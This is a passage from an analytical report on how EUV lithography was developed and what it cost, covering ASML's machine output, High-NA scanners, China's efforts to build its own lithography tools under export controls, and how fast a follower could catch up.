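TSMC limited its risk by introducing EUV gradually. It already had customers for 7-nanometre chips made with immersion DUV, and it used EUV for only about four layers in an improved version of that process. If the scanners had performed badly, TSMC could have kept selling chips made the old way. At 5 nanometres it used EUV for up to 14 layers, so a scanner problem would have stopped the whole product, but by then its engineers had a year of experience with EUV in production.

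The chipmakers and ASML depended on each other. Only ASML and its suppliers could change the source's design, but they needed the chipmakers' factories to learn how it behaved over months of continuous use. Work could go quickly once the parties agreed on the problem. For example, Trumpf and ASML took the module that isolated the stages of Trumpf's laser from prototype to industrial product in nine months, then demonstrated it to customers at ASML's laboratory in San Diego. But Benschop remembers that customers "practically crucified" ASML at conferences, where they would put its old source roadmap on the screen and compare it with what they had received.

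Customers had had money at stake since investing in 2012. In Benschop's view, the programme finally succeeded in 2018, when chipmakers were spending billions on EUV factories and machines, a year before any of them sold a product made with EUV.

### What six billion euros does not cover

ASML's *EUV lithography systems* says the company spent more than €6 billion on EUV research and development over 17 years, or about €350 million a year. It gives no dates, but 17 years ending around 2018 would have started in 2001, when ASML set up its small prototype team.

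Annual spending rose steeply over the period. ASML spent €7 billion on research and development for all its products in the five years to 2019, including €2 billion in 2019 alone. It must therefore have spent much of the EUV money late, when it had large teams working on the source and on reliability.

The €6 billion also covers only ASML's own research. It presumably leaves out the $2.5 billion that ASML offered for Cymer, since that was the price of a company. Trumpf spent about €250 million on its laser, the EUV LLC paid the American laboratories $250 million, and DARPA spent about $1 billion on advanced lithography, not all of it on EUV. Adding these four amounts to ASML's €6 billion gives about $11 billion. That total still excludes spending by Zeiss, the Japanese programmes, the mask and resist makers, and the chipmakers' own laboratories.

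A Nanowerk article estimated that industry and governments had spent $15 to $20 billion on EUV by April 2014, five years before production. It gives no breakdown, and its writer ran a firm specialising in nanoimprinting, a competing technique that presses patterns into the resist. The estimate is still plausible given the known costs, and the final total must be higher than whatever had been spent by 2014. A government that budgets for an EUV programme based on ASML's €6 billion would be planning for a fraction of the original cost, unless it can get the rest of the work for free.

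### How many machines ASML has built

ASML's output grew slowly at first and then quickly. The table leaves out the alpha demo tools.

| Year | EUV scanners | Year | EUV scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 6 or 7 in all | 2020 | 31 |
| 2013 | 3 | 2021 | 42 |
| 2014 | 5 | 2022 | 40 |
| 2015 | 2 | 2023 | 53 |
| 2016 | 5 | 2024 | 44 |
| 2017 | 10 | 2025 | 48 |
| 2018 | 18 | 2026 | about 65 expected, plus those with an NA of 0.55 |
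| 2019 | 26 | | |

WikiChip counts six NXE:3100s, while Hofman mentions one in 2010 and six more later. The figures for 2020 and 2021 are derived from Hofman's statements that ASML shipped its 100th EUV system in December 2020 and that 127 machines of the latest generation were in use at the end of 2021. From 2022 on, the table shows machines that ASML counted as sold, which can differ from the number shipped that year. For 2025, ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report, lists 44 standard scanners and four with an NA of 0.55, but press reports often give only the 44.

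By the end of 2025 ASML had delivered more than 320 machines. It took seven years to go from the first pre-production scanner to 10 machines a year, and four more to reach 42. Growth then stalled, and although ASML was trying in 2022 to raise output from about 40 machines a year to 60, it will reach that level only in 2026.

Suppliers were a large part of the problem. Sheila Leenders, who ran ASML's EUV factory, told Hofman in 2022 that hiring and building cleanrooms were easier than expanding the supply network. About 790 of ASML's suppliers provide parts and materials for its products, and a shortage of any essential part can delay a scanner. Zeiss is the hardest to replace because no other company makes the mirrors. A commentary on longform.social reports that ASML's loans to Zeiss had reached €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, largely to pay for more production capacity. Demand was also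 uneven. ASML described orders from outside the AI business as subdued in early 2025, and some customers produced more wafers by upgrading scanners they already had.

Since then demand has overtaken supply. ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV scanners and planned to raise it by 30 percent for 2027, to about 85. It was looking into another 30 percent increase for 2028, to about 110. By July, customers had booked nearly all the capacity through 2027, Euronext reported. By October, ASML said its planned capacity would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

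Even the company that invented the product, with full order books and money to lend to its suppliers, expects to add only about 20 to 25 machines a year. A follower with one working scanner would have to build its own supply network before it could equip an industry.

### The next machine, with an NA of 0.55

ASML's newest series, the EXE, is a second case for measuring the time from development to production. The industry calls these machines High NA because of their larger numerical aperture, which required completely different projection optics.

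The reason lies at the mask, where incoming and reflected light must stay apart. Because the optics shrink the pattern by a factor of four, the cone of light at the mask is much narrower than the one at the wafer. With an NA of 0.33, it extends 4.7 degrees to either side of its centre, and the beam arrives at an angle of 6 degrees, so the two do not overlap. With an NA of 0.55, the cone would extend 7.9 degrees and they would. Zeiss and ASML solved this by shrinking the pattern eight times in the direction of the overlap and four times in the other, which narrows the cone to 3.9 degrees in the first direction.

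The drawback is that a mask of the usual size produces a field half as large, 26 by 16.5 millimetres. A chip bigger than that needs two exposures that join almost perfectly, a technique called stitching. ASML (2026) and Intel are promoting a mask twice as long, which would restore the full field. Mask makers would then have to replace or adapt much of the equipment they use to make, inspect and move masks.

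ASML committed itself to the project in November 2016, when it agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9 percent of Zeiss's semiconductor business and to contribute about €760 million more to Zeiss's research and investment. Engineers had studied the design before then, so counting from 2016 understates the development time. ASML made the first shipment, to Intel, in December 2023, according to the encyclopaedia entry *ASML Holding*. That was seven years after the agreement and on the schedule ASML had given Hofman in early 2022.

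Intel's High-NA EUV machine weighs about 165 tonnes and costs about $380 million, according to *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026). Cutress saw it at Intel's Oregon site in April 2024, when installation had just finished and the first test wafers were still months away. Intel's installation was only a few weeks ahead of ASML's own, so the two companies were learning to run the machine at the same time. ASML shipped the first EXE:5200B, an improved model, in the second quarter of 2025.

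In July 2026 ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using High NA for some layers of some of its Panther Lake laptop processors and was shipping them to customers. Production thus began about two years and seven months after the first delivery, and nearly ten years after the agreement with Zeiss. ASML had been aiming for 2025, so production began about a year late.

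High NA went from first delivery to production in much less time than the nearly nine years that followed the first NXE:3100. But it started with a working light source, masks and resists that only needed adapting, and engineers who had run EUV factories for years. ASML (2025) reported that some customers rated its maturity well ahead of that of the earlier machines. Development before delivery took longer, at seven years, even though ASML and Zeiss were the most experienced EUV developers in the world and were mainly changing the optics and stages.

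Whether High NA is in volume production by late 2026 depends on how strictly one defines volume production. Intel sells chips made with High NA, and ASML says their yields match those of chips made on the standard scanners. By September Intel had processed more than a million wafers with High NA, though that figure includes testing and research. But no product on sale is known to depend on High NA. Intel has qualified the same layers on both types of scanner, so it can still make the processor without High NA, much as TSMC could fall back on DUV in 2019.

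Elsewhere the machines are still mostly in development. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, counted ten running at four customers in September, with three more in shipment or installation. In a July interview on ASML's results, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company was still discussing with customers how and when they would bring High NA into volume production (ASML, 2026). Huang expects the decision to depend on cost. A chipmaker gains from a $380 million scanner mainly on layers where one exposure replaces two or more on a standard machine, and few such layers exist so far.

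## China's attempts to build its own machines, 2002 to 2026

China's leading maker of lithography machines, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was founded in 2002, the year ASML became the market leader by sales. It has stayed far behind ASML. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an assessment by the American think tank CSIS, says SMEE makes only some DUV machines and i-line machines, an older type that uses 365-nanometre light from mercury lamps. Even in i-line, where SMEE is strongest, it has only 4 percent of the world market.

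The table shows what SMEE has announced and sold. Most of it comes from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

| Machine | Light | Finest features | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-line machines | 365 nm | Coarse layers, older chips | On sale |
| KrF scanner | 248 nm | 110 nm | Government contract worth about $16 million, December 2025 |
| SSA600 series | 193 nm, dry | About 90 nm | In series production by May 2025 |
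| SSA/800 | 193 nm, immersion | "28-nanometre" generation | Announced in 2023, still in customer tests in 2026 |

SMEE's most advanced product on the market is a 193-nanometre scanner, a type that ASML, Nikon and Canon were all selling in 2004. Its resolution is also much coarser than the Rayleigh limit for that light, which is 52 nanometres with the best dry lenses (NA 0.93).

The government contract gives a better idea of what SMEE can reliably deliver, because a customer is paying for stated performance. It specifies an overlay of 15 nanometres. Under the rule that overlay error can be at most a quarter to a third of the half-pitch, the smallest workable half-pitch is 45 to 60 nanometres. That is small enough for a machine that prints 110 nanometres, but not for an immersion scanner that prints 38.

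The SSA/800 was supposed to close much of this gap. State media reported its successful development but soon deleted the claim. Tom's Hardware says no factory has put it to work. SMEE said at a 2026 trade fair that the scanner was in the final stage of customer validation, according to a Chinese financial website cited in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since customers validate a machine before relying on it.

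### State money and scattered companies

Other Chinese toolmakers have done much better than SMEE. Domestic companies supplied 35 percent of the equipment that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier and above the government's 30 percent target. Their share was over 40 percent in etching and in thin-film deposition, but 18 percent in lithography, where they supplied mostly machines for older chips and for packaging. Naura, which makes etching and deposition equipment, has become the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment. A general shortage of money or engineers therefore can't explain SMEE's results.

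The third phase of China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has $47.5 billion, and the government is steering it towards lithography and chip-design software. That is more than four times the roughly $11 billion of identifiable spending on the original EUV effort, although the fund also supports other industries.

Since the end of 2025, chipmakers have also had to buy at least half the equipment for new production capacity from Chinese companies. The rule covers equipment of all kinds, so a chipmaker could probably comply by buying Chinese etching and deposition machines and keep using ASML's scanners. The rule therefore may not guarantee customers for Chinese scanners, although Tom's Hardware says it does.

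Some of the industry's leaders blame its structure. In March 2026 Wang Yangyuan, a co-founder of China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, joined the heads of the toolmaker Naura, the memory-chip maker YMTC and the software company Empyrean in calling the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They wanted the state to consolidate it.

Huawei, the electronics company, has taken on much of the coordination. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation in which several unnamed people said that Huawei invests in suppliers of lithography parts and helps toolmakers get their machines into chip factories. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, compares this to project management, because a prototype achieves nothing until thousands of suppliers and customers work towards the same goal. Huawei also tests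 machines on its own production lines. Nikon had no comparable customer at home in 2011, when Japan's chipmakers were in decline.

### What the export controls leave open

Chinese factories cannot buy EUV scanners, but they can still buy many DUV ones. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales to China, and in 2022 it widened its own controls. The Dutch government restricted exports of some DUV models in 2023. China still accounted for 14 percent of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, down from 41 percent in 2024.

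A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would tighten these limits. It would ban sales of immersion scanners to SMIC, Huawei, YMTC and two other Chinese chipmakers, and stop foreign companies from servicing the scanners those chipmakers already have. The servicing ban could do more immediate damage than the sales ban, because China makes all its advanced chips on ASML machines that are already installed. Chinese factories have been preparing for it by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

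Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match the American restrictions. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026, and by mid-November it had gained support but was not yet law. The Dutch foreign ministry objects to the bill's reach beyond American borders.

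ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only make Chinese companies build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but Chinese factories seem to prefer its machines whenever they can get them. SMIC has bought Chinese immersion scanners for testing and still relies on ASML's for production.

### An immersion scanner from Shanghai

SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips with ASML's immersion scanners. A Chinese immersion scanner would therefore mainly let Chinese chipmakers keep making the chips they can make now if they lost access to ASML's machines, parts or service.

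In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing such a scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2022. *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit* (Ma, 2025) notes that the report relied on two anonymous sources. Yuliangsheng is a spin-off of SiCarrier, a toolmaker that the newspaper has linked to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation. The newspaper compared the scanner, codenamed Mount Everest, to a model that ASML launched in 2008. SMIC hoped to use it on production lines from 2027.

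The machine reportedly prints chips of the "28-nanometre" generation in single exposures and could reach "7 nanometres" with multipatterning. Multipatterning depends on overlay, the accuracy with which the scanner aligns one exposure with another, as well as on the lens. Some kinds of multipatterning place the lines from one exposure between the lines from another, so any overlay error makes the gaps uneven. ASML's best immersion scanner keeps overlay within 2.5 nanometres while exposing 330 wafers an hour. The makers of the Chinese scanner have not published its overlay or its hourly output.

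In July 2026 Reuters identified the company leading production as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). An unnamed source told Reuters that Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Corporate records show that two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. It has no website. Aishengna was already more than two years old when Wang and the other executives called for consolidation, though Tom's Hardware sees the merger as a first response to those calls.

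The number of machines is uncertain. The Information, an American technology publication, reported plans for about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, for SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT. Three days later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 by the end of the year. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share staff and an address, so these may be different counts of the same machines.

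Reuters' source called this mass production, but that is too strong a term for five scanners that still need testing. ASML delivers about 130 immersion systems a year. Going from five to 20 in one year would also be a steep rise. ASML took two years to go from five EUV scanners to 18, although those were much harder to build. UBS, a Swiss bank, expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion scanners in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

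The scanners also contain foreign parts. Many important components come from Japan, and late deliveries have reportedly held 2026 output to about five machines. The Financial Times' sources said Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have come from the second-hand market. Each scanner needs a complete projection lens, so 20 machines would need 20 second-hand lenses or a Chinese lens that is good enough.

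Huawei's investment arm has invested in both of the weakest areas, optics and light sources. Its investments include Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which develops precision optics and was spun off from a maker of optical crystals, and RSLaser, a Beijing company that has supplied light sources for SMEE's older DUV machines and reportedly makes the one in the SSA/800. The market leaders in DUV light sources are Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer.

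If the ladder of milestones applied to immersion DUV, the Shanghai scanner would be a pre-production machine, because chipmakers are running it at their own sites. SMIC and Huawei are still testing it on relatively simple chips. ASML reached the pre-production stage with immersion DUV about 20 years ago.

### The Shenzhen prototype

Most of what the public knows about a Chinese EUV scanner comes from Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025). Its main sources, two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, said that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype was producing EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

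Former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired, built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and then recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. China began a campaign in 2019 to recruit chip experts working abroad, and Reuters found signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) in government documents. The sources said the project would have been almost impossible without the ASML veterans.

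About 100 recent graduates take apart components of EUV and DUV machines and put them back together. A camera above each desk records the work, and those who successfully reassemble a component get a bonus.

The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers working on it. Huawei keeps its own teams apart so that none knows what the others are working on. This helps keep the project secret, but it may also slow the work, because many of the problems that delayed ASML involved several parts of the machine at once. For example, tin from the source dirtied the collector.

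Some of the parts come from older ASML machines, and others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using intermediary companies to hide the buyer. Sources also said the prototype contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon told Reuters it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

ASML has never sold an EUV system in China, so the older machines were probably DUV scanners, which have no EUV mirrors or tin source to salvage. Since the graduates also work on EUV components, the project must have obtained some of those another way. Tom's Hardware mentions a separate report of a Chinese prototype built around an intercepted Cymer light source. That prototype may or may not be the same machine.

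The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor. An advanced ASML scanner is about the size of a school bus and weighs 180 tonnes. The team first tried to match that size and failed, then made the machine many times larger to get more power. Size matters little in a laboratory, but a factory that needs dozens of scanners would not have room for machines this large.

The prototype is behind ASML's machines mainly because the team has struggled to get mirrors like those from Zeiss. CIOMP, a state institute in Changchun, worked out how to bring the EUV light into the optical system, which got the machine running in early 2025. One source said the optics still needed a lot of refinement.

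The prototype has reached the milestone of producing EUV light, but whether it has produced a first image is unclear. Reuters' sources said it had made no working chips, but that does not rule out printing test lines on a wafer. Tom's Hardware says the machine has not exposed a wafer at all. No report of an exposed wafer seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The Shenzhen team has reached the milestones in a different order from the original effort. Kinoshita printed an image with simple mirrors decades before anyone assembled a complete scanner, but the Shenzhen team assembled a large machine before anyone reported an image from it. If the machine's optics cover a full field, the team could reach the first-image and full-field prototype milestones at the same time.

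The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Making working chips on a prototype is still well short of volume production. The nearest equivalent in the original effort came in 2008, when the Albany college made the first full-field test chips on ASML's alpha demo tool.

Public evidence, including patent filings and a recruitment notice in which CIOMP offers lithography researchers "uncapped" salaries, supports parts of the Reuters account. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that Chinese EUV machines were in development, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Yu gave no timetable.

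Earlier, in March 2025, several websites reported that Huawei was testing an EUV system in Dongguan, with trial production due in the third quarter of that year and wider use in 2026 (Li, *China's EUV breakthrough*). No primary source ever confirmed the reports.

### How the Chinese parts compare

The next table compares reported Chinese results with ASML's production machines. The light-source figures for Lin Nan and Harbin come from Tom's Hardware. None of the Chinese parts has been shown in a scanner that prints EUV images.

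| Part | Reported in China | ASML's machines | Place on the EUV ladder | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin Nan's laser source | 3.42% conversion efficiency | About 6% in 2017 | EUV light | Research result, from the trade press |
| Harbin's discharge source | About 100 W | 250 W in 2017, 600 W now | EUV light | Research result, from the trade press |
| Langdao's laser source | 15 W | 250 W in 2017, 600 W now | EUV light | Company claim |
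| Shenzhen prototype's mirrors | Need a lot of refinement | Good enough for production since 2019 | EUV light; no image reported | Anonymous source |
| Stages, judged by overlay | 15 nm, in a DUV scanner | 2 nm, in the NXE:3400B | None | Government contract |
| Photoresist | Draft standard for testing EUV resist | In production since 2019 | None | Forum post citing a state agency |

Lin Nan worked on light sources at ASML and now leads a research group in China. Reuters places the group at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, where it filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months, while Tom's Hardware describes Lin as a professor at Beihang University. The group heats tin with a solid-state laser instead of a carbon dioxide laser. China could then avoid copying Trumpf's carbon dioxide laser, which took 12 years to develop. However, the solid-state laser's shorter wavelength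 heats a denser plasma, which reabsorbs more of its own EUV light.

A conversion efficiency of 3.42 percent is better than the 2.5 percent of ASML's first machines with a pre-pulse, and Tom's Hardware puts the commercial minimum at about 5.5. But efficiency is only half of what determines power. ASML's 250-watt source put 21.5 kilowatts of laser power on the tin. At Lin's efficiency, the same amount of EUV light would take

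21.5 × 6 / 3.42 ≈ 38 kilowatts

The laser would have to deliver this in tens of thousands of well-aimed pulses a second for months, and good efficiency in the laboratory doesn't show that it can.

At the Harbin Institute of Technology, Zhao Yongpeng's group uses a laser to help start an electric discharge. This resembles the approach Xtreme Technologies was still pursuing in Germany in 2013, and it has the same weakness, electrodes that wear out. How useful the group's 100 watts would be depends on where the group measured it. ASML measures power where the light enters the scanner, and in its 250-watt source about a fifth of the EUV light from the plasma reached that point. If Harbin's figure refers to the plasma, a similar loss would leave about 20 watts. In a scanner with ASML's mirrors and stages, that would be enough for about 19 wafers an hour, compared with about 76 if the full 100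 watts entered the scanner.

Langdao Silex grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024 and presented its prototype in October 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the company claims more than 15 watts from a laser-produced plasma, with 90 percent of the components made in China, and expects to need three to five years to turn the prototype into a product. By the same calculation, a 15-watt source would expose about 14 wafers an hour. Langdao's source would fall between the 10 watts that ASML's customers had in 2011 and the 30 watts that Cymer reached in development in 2012, if it can hold its power as steadily as those sources did. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main remaining problems.

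Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, who thinks China may also be using such announcements to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects have to show results and attract more money. Ahn points out that Esol, a South Korean company, has also built an EUV source and printed a pattern, but for inspection equipment, and that this means little for chip production. Public announcements may also understate China's progress, because the secrecy in Shenzhen means that its most advanced work may go unannounced.

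Tsinghua researchers have also proposed an EUV source based on a particle accelerator. It would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around and remains an academic project.

Figures are available for China's light sources, but Reuters' sources gave only a general judgement of the mirrors. That is of little use, because a difference of a few percentage points in reflectivity can halve the light that reaches the wafer. A more powerful light source could make up for that loss, but not for the flare from rough mirrors.

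Evidence about China's wafer stages is indirect. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that ASML gets its stages from VDL, another Dutch company. A Chinese maker would have to replace them with stages that work in a vacuum. SMEE's 15-nanometre overlay is more than seven times the NXE:3400B's, but the contract was for a machine that prints coarse features, so the figure may understate what Chinese engineers can do. Overlay also depends on the optics and on the sensors that find the marks on the wafer. Figures from Aishengna's immersion scanner would be more informative, but the company has not published them.

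Photoresist may be the weakest area. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the immersion resist market, according to James (2026) in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. EUV resist is harder to make because so few photons expose each feature. In October 2025 the state standards agency invited comments on a proposed method for testing EUV resist, which SMEE was helping to draft, according to the forum user tokenanalyst in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. A common test would help laboratories compare materials, but laboratories also need a way to expose the resist, and Chinese resist makers cannot buy the kind of ASML machine that research centres elsewhere have had since 2006.

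## Which of those years a follower could skip

EUV lithography took 33 years to get from the first image to products on sale. For long stretches, few people worked on it, and they often lacked money or were waiting for a part from someone else. A follower doesn't have to repeat those stretches. The table divides the years in each interval among four causes of delay.

| Interval | From and to | Total | Money or demand | Dead ends | Suppliers | Building and testing |
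|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1997 | First image to EUV LLC | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1997–2001 | To the first scanned images | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2001–2006 | To ASML's alpha demo tools | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2006–2010 | To the first pre-production scanner | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2010–2013 | To the first scanner with an NA of 0.33 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2013–2017 | To a 250-watt source | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
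| 2017–2019 | To the first products | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | | 33 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 18 |

The dates are well documented, but dividing the years among causes took judgement because the causes overlapped. Any row could easily be off by a year or two.

Lack of money or demand delayed EUV by about ten years, most of them before 1997, when chipmakers could still get what they needed from DUV. Perhaps three of the first eleven years went into research that later machines depended on, such as better coatings and a plasma source small enough for a factory. After 2001, the success of immersion lithography and then the financial crisis delayed EUV by roughly two more years.

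By this report's count, skipping the dead ends would save a follower about three years, mainly those spent on xenon as a fuel and on an early laser design in which the tin droplet triggered its own pulse. One reader of the AI Futures Project's forecast commented that the speedup must be huge, and suggested measuring it from ASML's record. The saving is small because the original developers usually tried several approaches at once. The EUV LLC began with six light sources, so a bad one rarely held up everything else.

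Work on the light source counts here as building and testing, whichever company did it. The two years under "suppliers" are a guess at the time ASML lost because a much smaller company was developing the source.

That leaves 18 years of building and testing, more than half the total. A follower can shorten this work but can't skip it, because much of it has a minimum duration. The industry once wanted critical parts to last 30,000 hours, and testing one for that long takes almost three and a half years. A chip can take four months to go through a factory, so engineers who change the process and wait for finished chips get about three results a year. They had time for about six such rounds in the two years between the 250-watt source and the first phones. Engineers also use shorter tests on single layers, but these don't show whether the whole chip works.

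A rich follower can run more tests in parallel. ASML had two alpha demo tools and then six or seven pre-production machines to learn from. A state could pay for 20, but it would need mirrors for all of them.

### What a follower knows in advance

The most valuable thing a follower knows is that EUV lithography works. In 1997 American specialists ranked it fourth among the candidate technologies. Officials no longer have to back it without knowing whether it will work, or wonder whether a 13.5-nanometre wavelength, tin fuel and a laser pre-pulse are the right choices.

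Much of the detail is public too. CSET, the research centre that published VerWey's history, traces decades of progress through journal articles, patents and conference proceedings. These sources mostly record what a part achieved. For example, Fomenkov's papers give the size, speed and number of the tin droplets, but a follower still has to make a nozzle that releases 50,000 identical droplets every second for weeks.

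A follower benefits from the known route only if it can use that route. Several Chinese groups are working on solid-state lasers, discharges and accelerators, partly because they can't buy Trumpf's carbon dioxide laser. Any of these could be a new dead end, so export controls can reduce the three years that a follower would otherwise save.

### Hired engineers, stolen files and bought parts

In 2021 CSET asked seven semiconductor experts what China most needed to make its own chip equipment. According to the AI Futures Project, they ranked people with technical know-how first, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to inspection equipment combined. The panel was small, but its ranking is consistent with the Shenzhen team's reliance on ASML veterans. There is also a precedent in chipmaking, where Liang Mong Song and a group of engineers joined SMIC from TSMC and Samsung and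 made it a serious global competitor.

ASML can do little to stop such recruitment. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* reports that Huawei has been approaching ASML engineers on a large scale since at least 2020, and that confidentiality clauses are hard to enforce in China. Privacy law also limits ASML's ability to track former employees.

ASML reported in its annual report for 2025 that 52 percent of its employees had been there for less than five years, which gives a clue to how much these recruits can bring with them. New people can evidently become useful in EUV fairly quickly when they work beside experienced colleagues. A follower would also need to make new people useful, but with far fewer experienced colleagues to work beside them. ASML alone employs more than 16,000 people in research and development across all its products.

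The bigger limit is that much of the knowledge lies outside ASML, which makes only about 15 percent of an EUV scanner itself. A former ASML engineer may know how good a mirror has to be and how to mount it, but the people who know how to polish it work for Zeiss. This fits the Shenzhen prototype, whose weak point is its optics.

Stolen files have similar limits. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML and related institutions several times, according to the AI Futures Project. A former employee also took trade secrets to China, though ASML thought the loss was probably not material to its business. Drawings save design work and give tolerances. Stolen software could save much more work, since an EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, but the code controls particular hardware, so a follower with a different laser or different mirrors would have to rewrite parts of it.

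Bought parts help most at the beginning. A team with a second-hand stage or lens can start testing a complete system years before its own suppliers are ready. But an EUV scanner has more than 100,000 components, and the supply of parts on the grey market is too irregular to equip a factory.

Assured demand probably helps China more than the stolen files do. ASML's suppliers invested only when they saw a business case, and they had to guess whether EUV would be profitable. The AI Futures Project thinks China could want more than 100 machines a year for AI chips, whereas ASML's early customers wanted a few dozen. Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic DUV scanners because they could still buy better ones from ASML. They can't buy ASML's EUV scanners, so even a poor Chinese one would find buyers.

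### What a follower lacks

Zeiss keeps its EUV work in a subsidiary that ASML partly owns and that deals only with ASML. ASML's contracts also bar its other core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. So even without export controls, a new scanner company could not simply order the same parts.

ASML counted about 900 suppliers of parts for its machines, including the older types, in 2025. Many of these parts have substitutes, but Zeiss's mirrors and Trumpf's laser have none, and both companies led their fields before they started on EUV. Their Chinese counterparts mostly grew out of universities and state institutes and have much less experience of making the same part a hundred times.

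Measuring equipment is a less visible obstacle. A polisher can't correct an error that the instruments don't detect. Each mirror in the American test stand was accurate to about 0.24 nanometres, so the mirror makers needed instruments more accurate than that.

Masks need a second set of specialised machines. The electron-beam writers that draw the pattern come mainly from Austria and Japan. A follower could probably get its first products out without a tool like Lasertec's for inspecting masks with EUV light, since the original chipmakers developed their processes without one, but it would find mask errors more slowly, on printed wafers. Export controls also cover advanced machines for etching, deposition and measurement, which a factory needs to test an EUV scanner properly.

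Chinese chipmakers would be weaker partners than ASML's partners were. TSMC had sales of $122 billion in 2025, while SMIC had $8 billion in 2024. When a wafer comes out wrong, engineers have to work out whether the scanner or one of hundreds of other steps caused it, and they can do this much faster if they have already mastered the other steps. A low yield also hides small improvements in the scanner.

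Some of the know-how behind EUV has never been written down. In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University says that skills in particle control and hydrogen handling took decades to accumulate. He also argues that brute force can't produce EUV, because Nikon and Canon never succeeded. His point about hydrogen is stronger, because Nikon and Canon stopped for commercial reasons before they got that far.

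### How long each remaining stage could take

The estimates below are for a well-funded rival state at the stage China had reached by the end of 2026, with a large prototype that makes EUV light but has not been reported to produce an image. They leave out any speedup from AI.

| Stage still ahead | Original effort | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prototype prints full fields | 5 years (2001–2006) | 2 | 5 |
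| A chipmaker runs a pre-production machine | 4 years (2006–2010) | 2 | 5 |
| The scanner is fast and reliable enough for production | 7 years (2010–2017) | 3 | 7 |
| Products go on sale in volume | 2 years (2017–2019) | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 years | 9 | 21 |

**Printing full fields.** People close to the Shenzhen project expect working chips in 2030. The Albany college needed two years with its alpha demo tool to make test chips, so to meet that date the Chinese prototype would have to print full fields by about 2028, two years from now. A slower estimate is based on Nikon, which took four to six years to deliver a full-field machine after setting up its EUV department. Nikon started with more optical experience than China has, but China already has a machine to put the mirrors in.

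ASML took four years to reach a chipmaker, and spent about two of them waiting for money and for the light source. A follower with a state budget and a source already under development might need only the other two. In the slow case, the follower takes a year longer than ASML did, because its suppliers can make each part once but still have to learn to make it repeatedly.

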